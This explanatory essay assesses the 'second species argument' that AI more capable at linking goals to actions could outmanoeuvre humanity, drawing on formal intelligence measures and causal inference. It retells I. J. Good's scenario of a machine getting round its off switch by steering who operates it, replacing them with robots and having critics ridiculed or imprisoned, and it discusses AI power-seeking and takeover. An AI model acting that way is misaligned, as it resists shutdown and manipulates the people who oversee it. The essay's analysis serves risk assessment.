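# Does human power come from linking goals to actions, and could an AI use the same ability to outmanoeuvre humanity?

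## The argument and its premises

Humans decide what happens to most of the other large animals on Earth. Whether wild gorillas keep their forests depends on park budgets, mining permits and patrols against poachers. Much the same is true of tigers, although an adult tiger can easily kill an unarmed person. People who make the *second species argument* hold that humans came to dominate other animals through a mental ability, and that artificial intelligence (AI) with more of that ability could take control from humans as humans took it from other animals. The argument is among the oldest reasons for regarding advanced AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. Writers often shorten it to a sentence or two, but it has several premises, which need quite different kinds of evidence.

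The argument has to explain why humans have far more control over the world than other species do, though not total control. In the AI Impacts wiki entry *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart observe that when humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, the humans tend to get their way. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's long-term future.) In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points to Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as works of deliberate control on a scale that no other species has approached. He also notes that human control over other species has limits. Ridding a city of rats, for example, is difficult.

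### The ability in everyday terms

Suppose a herder loses goats to a tiger at night and wants the losses to stop. She could fence the pen, keep a fire burning, get a dog or move the herd, and she has to pick something that will probably work. *Goal-to-action mapping* is the ability to take a goal as input and produce actions that are likely to achieve it. To do this, the herder needs a *causal model*, a representation of what would change if she intervened, not just of what tends to occur together. A good fence would save goats, but raking away the tiger's paw prints would not, even though paw prints and dead goats tend to occur together. An *intervention* is an action that sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. For example, once she bars the gate, it stays shut regardless of what the wind or the goats do.

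The tiger also links a goal to actions, and it may be better at getting goats than the herder is at keeping them. The supposed difference is that the herder can apply the same ability to many other problems, such as a leaking roof, a lawsuit over grazing rights or a disease new to the village. *General intelligence*, in this sense, is the ability to link goals to actions across many domains, including new ones. *Power* is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and it depends on resources and opponents as well as ability. A herder who understands tigers well still can't build a fence without timber. Both terms have stricter definitions, but the everyday ones are enough to state the argument.

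### The argument in five steps

1. Human dominance over other animals rests mainly on understanding causes and linking goals to actions.
2. This ability is general, so it also works against opponents.
3. An AI could have the ability to a higher degree than humans do.
4. The AI's advantage would hold against humanity as a whole, and not only against single humans.
5. So an AI whose goals conflict with human goals could outmanoeuvre humanity.

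Step 1 is a claim about the past, and *cumulative culture* is a serious alternative explanation for human power. The term means knowledge and technique that improve over generations beyond what one person could invent.

Step 2 extends the argument from mastering nature to winning conflicts. An opponent is part of the world, and its behaviour has causes like anything else. A pit trap, for example, works because tigers keep to the same paths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in 2015, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces. He asked why the chimpanzees had not flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He added that a superintelligent machine could do this much better than humans.

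Step 3 requires only that such a machine be possible. Carlsmith supports it with physical comparisons. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, and computer chips run about ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at hundreds of metres a second, about a million times slower than optical communication. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. But fast hardware isn't enough to produce good plans, and these figures are weak evidence about *headroom*, the amount by which an ability could exceed the human level and still make a practical difference.

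Step 4 is much more demanding, because a machine might out-plan any single person and still lose to billions of people who hold the armies, laboratories and power stations. Carlsmith grants that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, but replies that artificial agents could also form groups and build technology.

The conclusion follows from steps 2, 3 and 4 alone. The history of humans and animals serves as evidence that an advantage in this ability leads to power at all.

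### How the argument developed

The worry is older than the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012), begins its timeline of such ideas with an essay that Samuel Butler published in 1863. Butler expected that a self-regulating power would become to machines "what intellect has been to the human race", and that humans would end up as the inferior race. His essay contains an early form of step 1, since he assumes that intellect gave humans their place.

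Alan Turing applied this idea to computers in two radio talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast by the BBC on 15 May, he said that people might keep control of the machines, for example by cutting their electricity when it mattered most, but that humans as a species would still feel "greatly humbled". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) places this warning at the start of the modern discussion. Turing ranked humans and machines by intelligence and concluded that the machines should be expected to take control, but neither passage explains how a more intelligent machine would stop people from turning it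 off.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a route to step 3. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Despite this risk, the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

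Five years later, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Good described how a machine might deal with the off switch. The machine could recommend who should operate it, selecting older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and recommend that they be well paid. Later it could replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed, and if necessary imprisoned. The machine does not have to overpower anyone until the last stage. Each recommendation works because the machine has a causal model of people, including what operators want and whom the public will laugh at. The passage illustrates step 2, but it is weak evidence for it because Good stipulates that the humans accept each recommendation.

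In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned the comparison into an explicit argument. According to the book's description at the Oxford Martin School (2014), humans are dominant because of the distinctive capabilities of their brains, although other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. Just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend on a machine with greater general intelligence. The description adds that humans have one advantage, which is that they make the first move.

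The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the *gorilla problem*, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares the humans building such machines to the ancestors of the modern gorilla, who accidentally created the lineage that led to modern humans around ten million years ago. Russell asks how gorillas feel about that.

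The name "second species" comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Ngo also made step 1 more specific. He wrote that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. The relevant comparison is therefore how well humans and AI perform the tasks humans use to maintain that control, rather than tasks such as chess.

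Carlsmith uses the argument but is candid about its weaknesses. In 2021 he called it "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. In 2024, at the start of his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he reduced it to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth and more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, that this is scary. He keeps it as an intuition pump, a picture that helps people feel a point without proving it. In the same year, Grace, Young and Hart instead broke the argument into separate premises and included objections. Their version goes further than the five steps above by concluding that the future would also lose most of its value.

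Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with a chapter called *Humanity's Special Power*. In a supplement to that chapter, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they point out that over thirty years humans received seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees received none. They decline to define intelligence precisely and use the word as a label for whatever lets humans predict and steer the world so well. They defend arguing without a definition by comparing it to a forest fire, which burns a person whether or not anyone understands the chemistry.

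Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, argues in terms of goal-to-action mapping. In *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power?*, recorded in August 2023 and released in March 2025, he debated Alexander Campbell, a former quantitative trader who founded the data company Rose AI. Campbell argued that superhuman intelligence does not necessarily bring vast power, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ensures that AI cannot become too powerful. Shapira strongly disagreed. Their discussion of goal-to-action mapping leads into the *outcome pump*, a thought experiment about an imaginary device that makes a specified outcome happen by whatever route. Because the device has no character, malice or ambition, one can use it to ask what the ability would be worth by itself. Shapira discussed the same idea in a 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, under the headings of "optimization-power"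 and "goal-completeness".

The appeal to Gödel is the weaker half of Campbell's case. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system that has a mechanical list of axioms and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. This limit on proof applies to human mathematicians working from fixed axioms as much as to machines. Outmanoeuvring someone requires a better plan than theirs, not omniscience. Campbell's other claim, that intelligence need not turn into vast power, is much harder to answer. It bears directly on step 4, and no definition of the ability can refute it, because power also depends on resources and opponents.

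### Ability and motive

Steps 1 to 4 concern only what an AI could do. Conflicting goals appear only in step 5, as a condition. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, separate capability from motivation in what they call the "Ur-argument" for AI risk. One premise is that AI systems smarter than humans would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals. Another is that natural pressures would push such systems to pursue power at human expense, unless safeguards or well-aligned goals prevented it.

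A person can accept the premise about effectiveness and doubt the one about power. Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI with distant goals to put itself in a good position to reach them, but are unsure that this would mean seizing resources. Someone who wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter could get famous first, pay people to follow, write scathing tweets or take over the world, and an observer who knows little about that person cannot predict which they will choose. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

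Figures of this sort are little guide to ability alone. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later, but he was estimating the joint probability of six premises. Two of these are that people will have strong incentives to build such systems and that some of those systems will seek power in unintended ways. A reader could therefore be certain of every claim about ability and still arrive at a low number. Shapira also defends separate claims in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, a June 2026 debate: that "godlike" AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even with aligned ones.

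The question of ability still comes first. Good told his story about the operators to show why people should watch the machines' "motivation", and that advice makes sense only if the machines could get round the switch. A human operator with hostile aims could also supply the conflicting goal, and the question of what the AI could achieve would be the same.

### An analogy and a mechanism

The argument is weak as a pure analogy because it rests on one case, in which humans differ from gorillas in many ways at once, including speech, dexterous hands, fire, long childhoods and knowledge passed down from earlier generations. An AI would share some of these features and lack others, and we cannot tell from a single case which of them gave humans their power over gorillas. AI Impacts lists two observations that count against any simple rule that the more intelligent party dominates: elephants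 are far more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them, and a calculator is better at sums than every human but does not dominate anyone.

Unlike a single case, a mechanism identifies the feature that produced a result, which gives us a reason to expect a similar result wherever that feature appears. If humans gained control by working out which actions would reach which goals, the calculator is not a counterexample, because it doesn't link goals to actions. Whether elephants are a counterexample depends on how much general ability they have and whether they would have any use for control over moths. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about causes and goals, and rather little on the gorillas.

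The mechanism also helps assess the difference that Carlsmith considers most important. Humans can steer much of how AI systems come about, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. This is a real advantage, the same one Bostrom calls the "first move". It lets people influence which goals an AI acquires and which resources it can reach. But it does not reduce what an AI of a given ability could accomplish once built, so its value depends on how well the builders control the result.

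The argument assumes that we can identify the ability separately from its success. If "intelligence" means whatever lets a species steer the world, then the most intelligent species is in control almost by definition, and human dominance cannot be evidence for that claim. Yudkowsky and Soares run this risk. Their forest fire analogy is a fair reply to people who want a definition before they will worry, but it does not help to explain why humans rule gorillas. Carlsmith avoids the circularity by saying that he means planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering and the like, not "optimization power" or "achieving objectives". But one item on his list, such as communication, might account for most of human dominance. Goal-to-action mapping is narrower than Carlsmith's cluster, but its definition also includes success, in the words "make it likely to come about". To explain human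 dominance, it needs a measure that separates the quality of an agent's choices from its resources, its luck and the weakness of its opponents.

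## What it means to link goals to actions

In goal-to-action mapping, an agent takes a goal and what it has observed so far, and produces an action. A thermostat does this in a very limited way. Its goals are temperatures, and its only actions are to turn the heating on or off. Because a poor choice can succeed by luck, an agent's ability depends on how much more likely its actions make its goals, and over how wide a range of goals and situations.

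"Likely" here means likely given what the agent could have known. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, so after a few rounds a sensible player says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was most likely to succeed on the evidence the player had. A single result, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of ability.

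The ability also differs from knowledge, from having goals and from power. A taxi driver illustrates each difference. A street map contains much of what she knows, but it can't take a passenger to the airport. The passenger supplies the goal, and she can achieve it without wanting to go there herself. If she has no car, or the police have closed the road, she still has the skill but can't get the passenger there.

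### Prediction and steering

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, divides the work of intelligence into two parts. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is acting to bring about a chosen outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is roughly one good way to grade predictions. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and she scores points equal to the probability she gave to whatever then happens. An honest forecast scores 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a claim that rain is certain scores 0.8, so she does better by exaggerating. If her score is instead the logarithm of that probability, her average is highest when she reports exactly 80 per cent, and she loses infinitely many points if she claims certainty and is wrong. Her total is also the same whether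 she treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no other rule both rewards honesty and has this property.

Good predictors that start from the same information tend to reach the same answers, because their predictions are checked against the same reality. For example, any AI that becomes good at predicting the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, and never plaid.

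Goals don't converge in this way. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, and further training won't bring their aims closer together. Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, any agent that pursues some outcomes over others without waste behaves as if it had probabilities and a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Evidence can show that the probabilities were wrong, but the theorem puts no limits on what the utility function values.

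Some of the skill in steering, however, is the same whatever the goal. People who learn to drive can use that skill wherever they later want to go. Goal-to-action mapping combines this transferable skill with prediction and does not include a particular goal. It requires predicting what would follow from each available action, which takes a causal model.

In real minds, predicting and steering are hard to separate. A physicist who wants to predict how particles behave has to plan an experiment, and may realise halfway through that she needs stronger magnets. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that nobody can make a superintelligence trustworthy simply by building one that only predicts. The chess program Stockfish steers chess games better than any human, and the stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost anyone, but both are useless outside their own domain, so a measure of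 general intelligence has to account for breadth.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's informal definition is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
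- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*.
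- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it gets almost no reward outside chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better, because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Looking ahead improves the score again. In one of Legg and Hutter's test environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it can then slide down for sixteen times the reward it would get by resting in that round. An agent will climb if it considers its next two rewards, but will stay at the bottom if it considers only the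 next one.

This measure partly separates an agent's choices from its resources, because every agent faces the same environments, so none can score well by starting with more resources.

The weights are more controversial. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The example also qualifies the claim that predictions converge, because predictors with the same data must also share some preference among the hypotheses that fit.

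A more technical problem is that the score depends on the choice of reference machine. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) constructs, for any given environment, a machine on which an agent's score is almost exactly half its performance in that environment. If the environment were chess, Deep Blue would rank near the top. Nor can anyone compute the exact score on any machine, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accept that this makes a practical test hard to build.

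These faults matter less for comparing humans with gorillas or machines than for ranking all possible agents. For those comparisons, only environments on Earth matter, and we could weight them by how often an agent would meet them. Hibbard likewise concludes that a measure's usefulness depends on how its weights abstract from the actual world.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to grade a single result. We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide the total number of outcomes by that count. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the agent's *optimisation power* in bits. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely outcomes, and 1,000 of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The ratio is 1,000, and log₂(1,000) is 9.97, so the agent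 exerted about 10 bits. Each further bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good, so reaching the single best outcome would take about 20 bits.

The result depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, makes this explicit with a default distribution, which gives how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing. If the herder's goats had an even chance of surviving the night anyway, their survival counts as one bit of optimisation, however elaborate her fence is.

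One also has to know what the agent wanted. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so a person could claim afterwards that some mind had wanted exactly that sequence and credit that mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer the agent's preferences and some to infer its power, then checking whether the two together predict anything further.

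An early commenter on the post objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals, so a billionaire with mediocre judgement may get more bits than a clever poor person. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky therefore divided optimisation power by the resources used and called the result intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), similarly defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

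Dividing bits by tries gives odd results, though. A random searcher who keeps the best of 1,000 tries typically gets an outcome in roughly the best thousandth, which is about 10 bits. With a million tries, it gets about 20 bits. The method hasn't changed, but the bits per try have fallen by a factor of 500. It's fairer to give two agents the same resources and compare how many bits each achieves.

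### Goal-completeness

Shapira calls an AI *goal-complete* if it can take any goal as input and output actions that effectively steer the future towards that goal. He models the term on Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He suggests that a goal-complete AI could likewise pursue any goal that any other AI pursues.

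Shapira also uses the comparison to forecast that AI will converge on general goal engines, with the particular goal loaded in like software. He expects this because computing hardware took the same path. The arcade game Breakout ran on circuits designed for that game alone, whereas a modern electric toothbrush, like almost every other device, runs its program on a general processor. But manufacturers adopted general chips partly because they were cheap and reliable, so the analogy gives little guidance about products in which a general planner would be neither.

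The usual objection to goal-completeness comes from the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem implies that no search method beats blind guessing when results are averaged over all possible problems. Suppose two boxes may each contain a coin, and we average over all four possibilities. Whichever box we open first contains a coin in two of the four cases, and its contents give no information about the other box, so no strategy finds a coin faster on average than any other. Hibbard proved a similar result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. He gave equal weight to all environments of the same size and excluded any that could return to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

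If the same held for goals, a brilliant planner would do no better than a random one on average across all goals. The standard reply is that the real world is structured. The past contains no information about the future in Hibbard's equally weighted environments, but in the real world tigers keep to the same paths and fences stay where people put them. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not weight environments equally.

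Another weakness of the objection is that a goal-complete agent receives its goal as an input, so it doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. Suppose one action leads to outcome A and another to outcome B. There are four possible goals: only A counts as success, only B does, both do, or neither does. An agent that reads the goal and knows what the actions do succeeds in three of the four cases, while a random agent succeeds in two on average. An agent that understands its world therefore keeps its advantage when we average over goals alone.

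The advantage almost vanishes for goals that specify the exact position of every atom, because no realistic agent can predict or control its effects so finely. Yudkowsky makes a related point, that optimisation is futile for an agent with maximally disordered preferences. Human goals are much less specific. The herder doesn't care where each blade of grass ends up, so a vast number of arrangements count as success.

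"Complete" is still too strong. A system is either Turing-complete or not, whereas steering can be more or less effective. A machine that acts at random would eventually achieve any goal within its reach, and Shapira accepts that such a machine is a degenerate case of his concept. Anyone making a claim about this ability should therefore state which goals and worlds it covers and how quickly the agent succeeds in them.

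### Power as a function of several inputs

An agent's power depends on how well it chooses, but also on what it knows, what it can reach, how much time it has and what its opponents do. A simple model lets us vary these one at a time. In the model, a locked door stands beside a panel of n switches. Each switch can be up or down, so the panel has 2^n settings, and exactly one opens the door. With twenty switches, the panel has 1,048,576 settings.

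A prisoner who has memorised the right setting can't open the door without reaching the panel. A visitor who can reach every switch but doesn't know the setting has a 1 in 2^n chance with each random try at n switches. She is certain to get in if she tries every setting in order. At one setting a second, twenty switches would take her up to about twelve days, and she would never learn why the last setting worked. Populations can search in the same way over many generations. But trying every setting soon becomes impractical as the number of switches grows, and forty switches could take almost 35,000 years.

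Suppose the visitor knows the correct position of m of the n switches and has time to try t different settings. Her chance of opening the door is t / 2^(n−m), up to a maximum of 1, so knowing one more switch helps her as much as doubling her time. If a guard throws her out after three wrong tries, she has about one chance in 350,000 of opening a twenty-switch door when she knows none of the switches. The guard can't stop her if she knows nineteen, because she then needs two tries at most. If he changes the setting every night, what she knew about the previous day's setting no longer helps her.

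Goal-to-action mapping differs from inputs such as knowledge, time and allies, but it can increase them. A capable visitor might trace the wires, notice which switches have worn paint, bribe the guard or take the door off its hinges. Step 2 of the second species argument relies on this, because an agent that is good at reaching goals can also make knowledge, time and allies its goals. But if the wires run through concrete, nobody knows the code and the hinges are on the other side, even a superb planner can only guess.

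*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) measures something close to the opposite of ability. It measures an agent's control over its surroundings without reference to any particular goal. The researchers noted that a player of the board game Othello is usually better off with more available moves, and that money similarly gives a person more options. Counting actions is not enough to measure this control, because some actions lead to the same result and others have unpredictable results. They therefore treat the world as a communication channel, whose input is the agent's sequence of actions and whose output is its sensor reading some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information, in bits, that the later reading could contain about the actions.

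A visitor who can set and see all twenty switches has 20 bits of empowerment, because she can produce 2^20 distinguishable results. If she can see only whether the door is open, she has 1 bit, and someone who can't reach the panel has none. The door code doesn't affect these figures, because empowerment measures what an agent's position allows, whether or not the agent knows how to use it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* proposes a very similar quantity as a measure of "intelligence power" and argues that high values come only from modelling the consequences of one's actions. A visitor who flips the switches at random and watches them is a counterexample, since she has a high value without understanding anything.

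### Is "intelligence brings power" a tautology?

Legg and Hutter accept that a high score means success "by definition", even if an agent achieves it with an enormous table of precomputed answers. This is reasonable for engineers who want machines that work, but it is a problem for anyone who uses intelligence to explain success. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the blogger XiXiDu proposed deleting the word "intelligence" from a sentence to see whether anything is lost. One of his examples is the claim that an AI will use superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world. With "superhuman intelligence" deleted, the AI still takes over by inventing nanotechnology, and the reader has lost no information about how.

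A commenter replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, because it might have won through a head start or weak competition. Similarly, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck. I think this reply is right, but it works for the cheetah because anyone can time a cheetah before the race, and a general's intelligence is harder to test. Another commenter pointed out that one in sixteen generals would win four evenly matched battles in a row by chance.

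The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the problem again in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, the people who have the most of it, such as physicists, don't run the world. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

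The Stalin example damages Legg and Hutter's definition less than it seems to, because their measure puts every agent into the same environments. What Stalin achieved with the Soviet state at his command therefore counts for little unless he would also have done well without it. Patel's second point is harder to dismiss, because he identifies an observation that would count against the claim, namely people who plan very well and remain powerless. But he offers no data for it, and differences among humans may be a poor guide to much larger differences in ability.

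The claim has content if one first tests agents on unfamiliar problems, with equal resources and time, and then uses their scores to predict who will win a separate contest. For humans and gorillas, the tests would have to measure something other than who controls the forest, and the difference in ability would have to predate the difference in control. Even then, showing that the better planner wins when all else is equal would not be enough for the second species argument, because an AI would start with fewer resources than humanity as a whole. The argument also needs an estimate of how large a disadvantage in resources a given advantage in ability can overcome. This is easy to calculate for the switch panel, where knowing one switch helps as much as having twice the time, but for conflicts between an AI and a civilisation the estimate has to come from evidence.

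## Why choosing actions requires causal knowledge

An agent that links goals to actions has to predict what would happen if it acted. Records of what usually happens can mislead it, even when complete and accurate. Suppose a village healer keeps notes on 200 patients with the same fever, half of them mild cases and half severe. Because her herb is scarce, she gives it to only 100 of them, mostly severe cases.

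| | Took the herb | Went without |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 recovered (58%) | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) |

The herb helps both mild and severe cases, but the herb group did worse overall because four-fifths of its patients were severe cases. If the healer treated everyone, she could expect 90 per cent of the mild half and 50 per cent of the severe half to recover, or 70 per cent of all patients. If she treated no one, those figures would be 80 and 30 per cent, or 55 per cent overall. An agent that follows the correlation in the bottom row will stop giving the herb, and 15 more patients in every hundred will fail to recover.

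These predictions assume that severity was the only thing that influenced both the healer's choices and the patients' recovery. Such a common cause is called a *confounder*, and collecting more notes does not remove it. With 200 million patients and the same healer, the raw rates would still be 58 and 70 per cent. For this reason, Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that larger datasets alone will not teach machines about causes. They give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and get the highest grades, even though struggling students would not do better by working less.

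### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels.

1. *Association* concerns seeing. How likely is a patient to recover, given that she took the herb? The notes give 58 per cent.
2. *Intervention* concerns doing. How many patients would recover if the healer gave everyone the herb? The answer is 70 per cent.
3. *Counterfactuals* concern how things would have gone if the past had been different. A severe patient went without the herb and did not recover. Would he have recovered with it?

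Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains why the levels come in this order. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse is not true. Even a perfect experiment can't show how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can repeat that patient's illness without the drug.

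A *causal graph* consists of variables and arrows, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the healer's village, there is an arrow from severity to the herb, because severity affects who gets it, and there are arrows from both severity and the herb to recovery. Pearl's *do-operator* represents an intervention on such a graph. To apply do(herb), we remove every arrow that points to the herb and set that variable to "given" for every patient. The rest of the graph stays as it was. The two predictions then differ only in their weights:

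- P(recovery | herb) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58
- P(recovery | do(herb)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The first line uses the mix of mild and severe cases among patients who got the herb, and the second uses the mix among all patients. A randomised trial removes the same arrow in practice, because treatment is assigned by coin toss instead of by the healer's judgement. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) describes the do-operator as a model of such a trial.

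The right weights depend on the graph, which the table does not show. Suppose the healer had handed out the herb at random and recorded severity a week later. The arrow would then run from the herb to severity, and the same 200 entries would mean that the herb makes most fevers severe. She should then go by the raw rates and stop using the herb.

Correlations can also make a harmful policy look good. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure, which is a sign of natural resistance to the disease. About 74 per cent of the treated patients survive, against 32 per cent of the others. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40 per cent if no one did, because the drug helps resistant patients and harms the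 rest. Under the doctors' selective practice, 44 per cent survive, more than under either blanket policy. A health official who saw the survival rates of treated and untreated patients and made the drug compulsory would reduce overall survival from 44 to 25 per cent.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their *causal hierarchy theorem* that for almost every system of causes, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions at the step from association to intervention.

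The proof shows how to construct, for any system of causes, another system that would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. For example, a hidden trait of each patient might determine how severe the fever becomes, whether the healer offers the herb and whether the patient recovers, while the herb itself does nothing. With the right mix of traits, the healer's notes would be the same, but 64 per cent of patients would recover whether she treated everyone or no one.

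A similar gap separates interventions from counterfactuals. Suppose trials show that 50 of every 100 severe patients recover with the herb and 30 recover without it. Of the 70 who do not recover without it, the herb might save as few as 20, if it never harms anyone, or as many as 50, if it harms all 30 who would have recovered anyway. So the chance that it would have saved a particular untreated patient who did not recover is between 29 and 71 per cent, and a bigger trial of the same kind would not narrow the range.

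Scientists can still learn about causes from observations if they add assumptions about the graph. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that these assumptions sometimes rest on background or expert knowledge. The healer, for instance, knows that she judged the fever before she gave the herb. An agent can also experiment. Lange and Kording point out that people do learn about causes by acting and watching the result, which is much easier than inferring them from passive data. If the healer gave the herb to every second patient regardless of severity, a simple count would give her the right answer.

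### Adapting to new conditions

The hierarchy theorem limits what observations can establish, but it leaves open whether an agent needs a causal model to act well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent does need one to cope with a wide enough range of changes in its environment, and cannot rely only on other regularities that happen to work.

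In their set-up, the environment is a causal graph with a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent may observe some of the variables. It makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Then an intervention changes the environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Its *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The theorem has three main assumptions:

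- The agent has low regret under every local intervention, which is a change to a variable that does not depend on the other variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter for its utility. A nurse who predicts which patients will recover meets this condition, but a healer who treats them does not.
- No single decision rule is best in every version of the environment.

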